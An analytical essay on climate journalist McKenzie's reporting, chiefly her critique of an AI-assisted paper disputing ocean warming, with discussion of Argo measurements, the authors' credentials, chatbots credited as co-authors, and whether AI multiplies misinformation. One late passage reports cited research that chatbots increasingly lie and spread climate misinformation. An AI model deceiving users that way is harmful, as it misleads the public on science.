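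The animals were grey wolves with edited genes. Beth Shapiro and her team at Colossal had changed 20 sites on 14 genes, mostly to alter the wolves' appearance, and had inserted no ancient genes directly, Scientific American reported. Shapiro argued that Colossal defines a species by its form and wanted a functional version of the dire wolf, since an exact genetic copy isn't possible. But Jeanne Loring, a stem-cell biologist, said in Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to 'De-extinct' Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started*, "I don't think they de-extincted anything." Colossal rebutted its critics quickly and grew increasingly combative.

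Even by Shapiro's definition, some of the coverage went too far. Time put one of the wolves on its cover under the word "Extinct", crossed out in red. The New Yorker published its story the same Monday, and its spokesperson told The Free Press that the magazine had not agreed to an embargo.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter of 29 December, McKenzie picked attacks on science as the year's most important climate story. The loss of federal climate information, which she reported on that year, is one example, and the threat assessment is another. The dire wolf case is different because a company exaggerated real science and parts of the press helped. In March 2026, she wrote about the press again in an article on The Free Press, and she also wrote an article on an AI-assisted paper.

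## Reporting on climate misinformation and AI

Both articles are about misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread with intent to deceive. Intent is much harder to show than error, since many people sincerely believe false claims.

The first article, McKenzie's *Reasonable doubt? How The Free Press covers climate change* (2026), came out on 12 March in the Bulletin magazine's issue on disinformation. Drollette (2026) wrote in his *Introduction* to the issue that trickery is as old as the Trojan horse, but that AI now lets people make so many realistic fakes that they may overwhelm any timely effort to sort out what is real. Several of the issue's articles are about war. Herbert Lin set out three scenarios in which AI helps push a crisis towards nuclear escalation, and Polina Sinovets examined Russia's false warnings in 2022 that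 Ukraine would detonate a "dirty bomb".

McKenzie wrote about The Free Press, a news site, and none of the 34 works she cites is about AI. Bari Weiss started the site after resigning from The New York Times. In October 2025, Paramount, the parent company of CBS News, announced that it would buy the site. McKenzie cites the announcement and a report on the fall of CBS's climate team later that month. The site's growing influence was probably one of her reasons for examining it.

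McKenzie cites five Free Press articles on climate and energy from 2023 to 2025, three of which are confessions. In one, the writer regrets helping the Standing Rock pipeline protests go viral. In another, Ted Nordhaus says he used to think climate change would end the world. The third is by Patrick Brown, a climate scientist who had just co-written a study in Nature showing that climate change had raised the risk of explosive wildfires in California by 25 per cent. A week later, according to Grist, he told Free Press readers that he had tailored the study to what editors at leading journals seemed to want. An admission like this is persuasive because the author appears to be testifying against himself, but it concerns how Brown framed one study and doesn't show that the 25 per cent figure is wrong.

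McKenzie's other sources suggest she didn't treat every doubt as denial. She cites NPR's story about errors in an Energy Department climate report, but also a Nature commentary in which Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that presenting the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual" was misleading. Critics of alarming climate coverage often make the same complaint, and they are right on this point.

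### A paper against ocean warming

The second article is about a much cruder claim. On 10 March 2026, the journal Science of Climate Change published *IPCC's Earth Energy Imbalance Assessment*, a 34-page paper by Jonathan Cohler and five co-authors. The IPCC is the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. McKenzie received a press release that credited "Leading Scientists" with finding "Fatal Flaws" in measurements of ocean heat.

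The title of her reply for the Bulletin begins *A clarinetist, a high school student, and four climate deniers* and then mentions that they had help from AI. The newsletter of 23 March, reposted as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), identifies McKenzie as the journalist who received the press release. Her article almost certainly appeared between 16 and 20 March, because she wrote that the release had arrived "last week" and Mother Jones had republished the article by 21 March. The Mother Jones title for the Climate Desk version, *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers*, replaces "four" with "Some".

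The measurements come mainly from Argo, a fleet of nearly 4,000 robotic floats. A typical float drifts about a kilometre below the surface. Every ten days or so it sinks to 2,000 metres, then records temperature and salinity on its way up and sends the readings to a satellite. Scientists use the readings to estimate ocean heat content, the energy stored in the sea. They multiply the change in temperature by the mass of the water and its capacity to hold heat, and use statistics to estimate the values between floats. Because the ocean takes up most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap, its heat content is the best guide to Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it gives off.

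Cohler and his co-authors argue that the errors in these estimates are too large to show whether the ocean is warming. A sympathetic commentary, *A New Study Challenges the Climate Establishment's Key Warming Metric* (2026), puts the imbalance at 0.7 watts per square metre, plus or minus 1 watt, a range that would include zero. On social media Cohler went further and wrote, "The oceans are not 'warming' let alone 'boiling.'" That doesn't follow even from his own premises, because floats that can't detect warming can't rule it out either.

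McKenzie took the paper to Henri Drake, a professor of Earth system science at the University of California, Irvine, who told her that it "gets everything completely backwards". He explained that the scientists who designed Argo chose the number of floats because it was the most cost-effective way to measure ocean warming within the uncertainty they wanted. Kevin Trenberth, who contributed to three IPCC assessments, called the paper "absolute nonsense" and said he didn't want to waste time on it.

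Drake's answer shows that the designers had thought about the problem, but not that they solved it. Other research provides the missing evidence. The preprint *Six-fold reduction in ocean heat content estimate uncertainty since 1960* covers the top 2,000 metres of the ocean and counts eight groups of possible error. In *Ocean Heat Content Sets Another Record in 2025*, Pan, Cheng, Abraham and colleagues (2026) estimated that the same layer gained about 23 zettajoules (23 billion trillion joules) in 2025, plus or minus 8. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, the gain is about 1.4 watts per square metre, and even the low end of the range is well above zero.

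Even if the commentary's figure of 1 watt were right for a single year, the conclusion wouldn't hold over longer periods. An imbalance of 0.7 watts adds about 11 zettajoules a year, and an error of 1 watt equals about 16, so the error could obscure one year's warming. Over twenty years, however, the heat adds up to about 225 zettajoules, too much for an error of 16 in the first and last totals to obscure. Only an error that kept growing in the same direction could be mistaken for the warming, and scientists do have to watch for drifting sensors. They can also check the floats against sea level, which satellites measure separately and which rises partly because water expands as it warms.

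The uncertainty is a legitimate subject of study. In *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026), Sukianto and five colleagues worked on better ways to calculate the uncertainty, using data from 2004 to 2022. A more realistic threat to the measurements is a loss of funding for the observing network, which Eos covered in *Changes in funding could tank quality of ocean heat content data*.

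McKenzie left out the paper's other main argument. In an interview with Newman (2026), for *New Climate Study Debunks Key UN IPCC Dogma*, Cohler called the heat figures "computational artifacts rather than measurements of real physical energy" and the whole process a "category error". The interview came after her article, but the paper's title already included "physically invalid". The objection looks weak. Ocean heat content is calculated, but so is almost any total measured by sampling, and amounts of energy can be added together. A sentence or two on this would have made her rebuttal more complete.

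### Six authors and four chatbots

McKenzie wrote more about the paper's authors than about its physics. Cohler is an acclaimed clarinetist with an undergraduate degree in physics from Harvard, and the paper listed his affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT told the Bulletin that he had been an "Affiliated Artist-Private Lessons" in Music and Theater Arts from 20 October 2025 to 1 February 2026, a role that ended more than five weeks before the paper came out. MIT added that researchers should generally list an MIT affiliation only when they did the research as part of their role there.

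Co-author David Legates is a former geography professor who lost a White House position during the first Trump administration after publishing climate science papers under its imprint without approval. Kesten Green is a marketing scientist. Willie Soon, an astrophysicist, failed to disclose fossil fuel funding when publishing earlier research. Ole Humlum is an emeritus professor of geosciences at the University of Oslo, so at least one author had spent a career in a relevant field. The sixth author is a high school student.

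The paper could still be right, since an amateur could in principle find an error that oceanographers had missed. But the press release presented the authors as leading scientists whom journalists should trust, so McKenzie was right to check. She invited all of them to respond. Cohler declined to discuss his affiliation or the criticisms and referred readers to the full paper. The others didn't answer.

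She was less careful when she called the paper "disinformation". The MIT affiliation was misleading, but Cohler's posts and interviews are consistent with him believing what he wrote. Her evidence better fits "misinformation", the word she used at the end of the article.

In their acknowledgements, the authors credited Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with substantial contributions to the drafting, research and conceptual development. They wrote that the chatbots had also provided "critical independent 'peer review'", but a chatbot that helped write a manuscript is no more independent of it than a co-author is. The authors wanted to give the AI tools fuller credit and called journals' refusal to list them "prejudice and discrimination". Journals usually explain that an AI tool can't take legal or ethical responsibility for the work. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, had made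 the same point about an earlier paper by some of the same people.

That 2025 paper listed the chatbot Grok 3 as lead author, ahead of Cohler, Legates and both Soons, and disputed that humans are causing global warming. The journal published it within 12 days of submission, AFP reported. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher at the University of Maryland, said that anyone can claim that an AI wrote a paper and that it is therefore unbiased, but nobody can verify the claim. His comments appeared in a version of the AFP story that NDTV ran as *The Great Climate Change Challenge*.

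One climate blogger gave the paper to Grok. Its response, reproduced in *Latest Use of AI* (2025), criticized the paper for cherry-picking and included the sentence "I didn't write this paper". A chatbot's denial is poor evidence of authorship, since the chatbot has no general record of other users' requests. But the exchange suggests that users can get either side of the argument from Grok, so its name on a paper adds nothing to the case for the paper's conclusions.

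### Why she thinks AI makes the problem worse

McKenzie starts from Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle, which Drake had brought up. It holds that refuting a false claim takes ten times as much energy as producing it. She argues that AI is "supercharging" the law by making false claims easier to produce, so scientists fall further behind.

McKenzie needed to explain why AI would help people who write bad papers more than people who refute them, and she didn't. Suppose a bad paper takes a week to write and ten weeks to refute. If AI cuts the writing to a day but doesn't speed up the refutation, refuting the paper takes seventy times as long as writing it, up from ten. If AI also cuts the refutation to ten days, the ratio returns to ten. Scientific American's *Climate Misinformation Is Rampant. AI May Be Able to Stop It* reports that Australian and British researchers are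 already trying to use AI to detect and debunk false climate claims. McKenzie may still be right, because someone writing a false paper can leave mistakes in it, while anyone using AI to refute it has to check every line of the answer.

McKenzie's argument is weaker if AI-written papers repeat old claims. Gavin Schmidt of NASA called the Grok 3 paper a "retread", and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, told AFP that AI was being used to make an old, false argument look new. If so, scientists can often reuse an old answer, which takes much less work than writing a new one. They would still have to recognise the old argument under its new technical language, which a reader without training probably couldn't do.

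Her evidence for a trend is also thin. It consists of one paper, that paper's predecessor with the Grok byline, and Drake's judgement that there is "so much more bullshit" than scientists can debunk. She didn't establish how long the paper had taken to write or how long it would have taken without AI. Legates and Willie Soon were disputing climate science long before chatbots could help them. Brandolini's law is a saying, so its factor of ten is weak evidence.

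McKenzie also worried more generally about researchers who use AI to edit or write their papers. The tools can introduce errors and "hallucinations" (plausible falsehoods), and readers may be unable to tell a paper that AI polished from one it wrote entirely. Both concerns are reasonable, but she gave no example of a hallucination in the Cohler paper. Drake found fault with its main argument, and people could make bad arguments about the climate without AI.

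The website Climate Cosmos better illustrates her point about how easily misinformation can be produced. Truthdig's *AI 'Slop' Is the Latest Face of Climate Denial*, which carries reporting by the climate news site DeSmog, describes the site's video on the ten snowiest cities in Hawaii. Many of the site's articles support climate action, and its director told DeSmog that the company had no interest in publishing misinformation. Unlike the Cohler paper, this kind of material doesn't require an author with a cause. Chatbots can also mislead people directly. Hertsgaard (2026), in *The AI Boom Is a Climate Bust*, cited research that they increasingly lie, and argued that AI is spreading climate misinformation across the internet. These reports from 2025 and 2026 make it more plausible that AI is adding to the amount of misinformation, but they don't measure the difference in effort between producing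 it and refuting it.

McKenzie was openly unsure whether she should have written about the paper. Cohler had posted a screenshot showing more than 5,000 posts about it on one platform, and one of his own posts had nearly half a million impressions. She thought he was probably addressing an echo chamber, and she admitted, "I may do more harm than good." She decided that such papers were kindling for people who were already "just asking questions" about climate change, and that it was worth pointing out how much easier AI had made them to produce.

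The decision was close. Impressions count how often a post appeared on a screen and don't show that anyone believed it. Her article also introduced the paper to readers of the Bulletin and Mother Jones who would otherwise never have heard of it. But a journalist who searched for the paper that week would have found its authors' claims easily, and the exchange with MIT gave them something they couldn't have got from the paper.

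### Other writing on AI

These are McKenzie's only traceable published views on AI. None of her known articles is about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend), catastrophic risks from AI, or data centres, although data centres' electricity use would be a natural subject for someone who had reported on bitcoin mining. In the Bulletin's *climate policy* listing, David Callaway wrote the article on the AI industry. McKenzie's two articles there are a piece on climate history and an opinion article, *Americans elect a climate change denier (again)*.

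McKenzie also examined doubtful claims unrelated to AI. The newsletter that promoted her article on the Cohler paper led with another of her stories, about the Trump administration's attempt to stop five wind projects on national security grounds. McKenzie, who had made attacks on science her theme of 2025, found that the supposed threat was largely illusory. The projects had already gone through extensive reviews, including by the Defense Department, and judges weren't accepting the government's argument.
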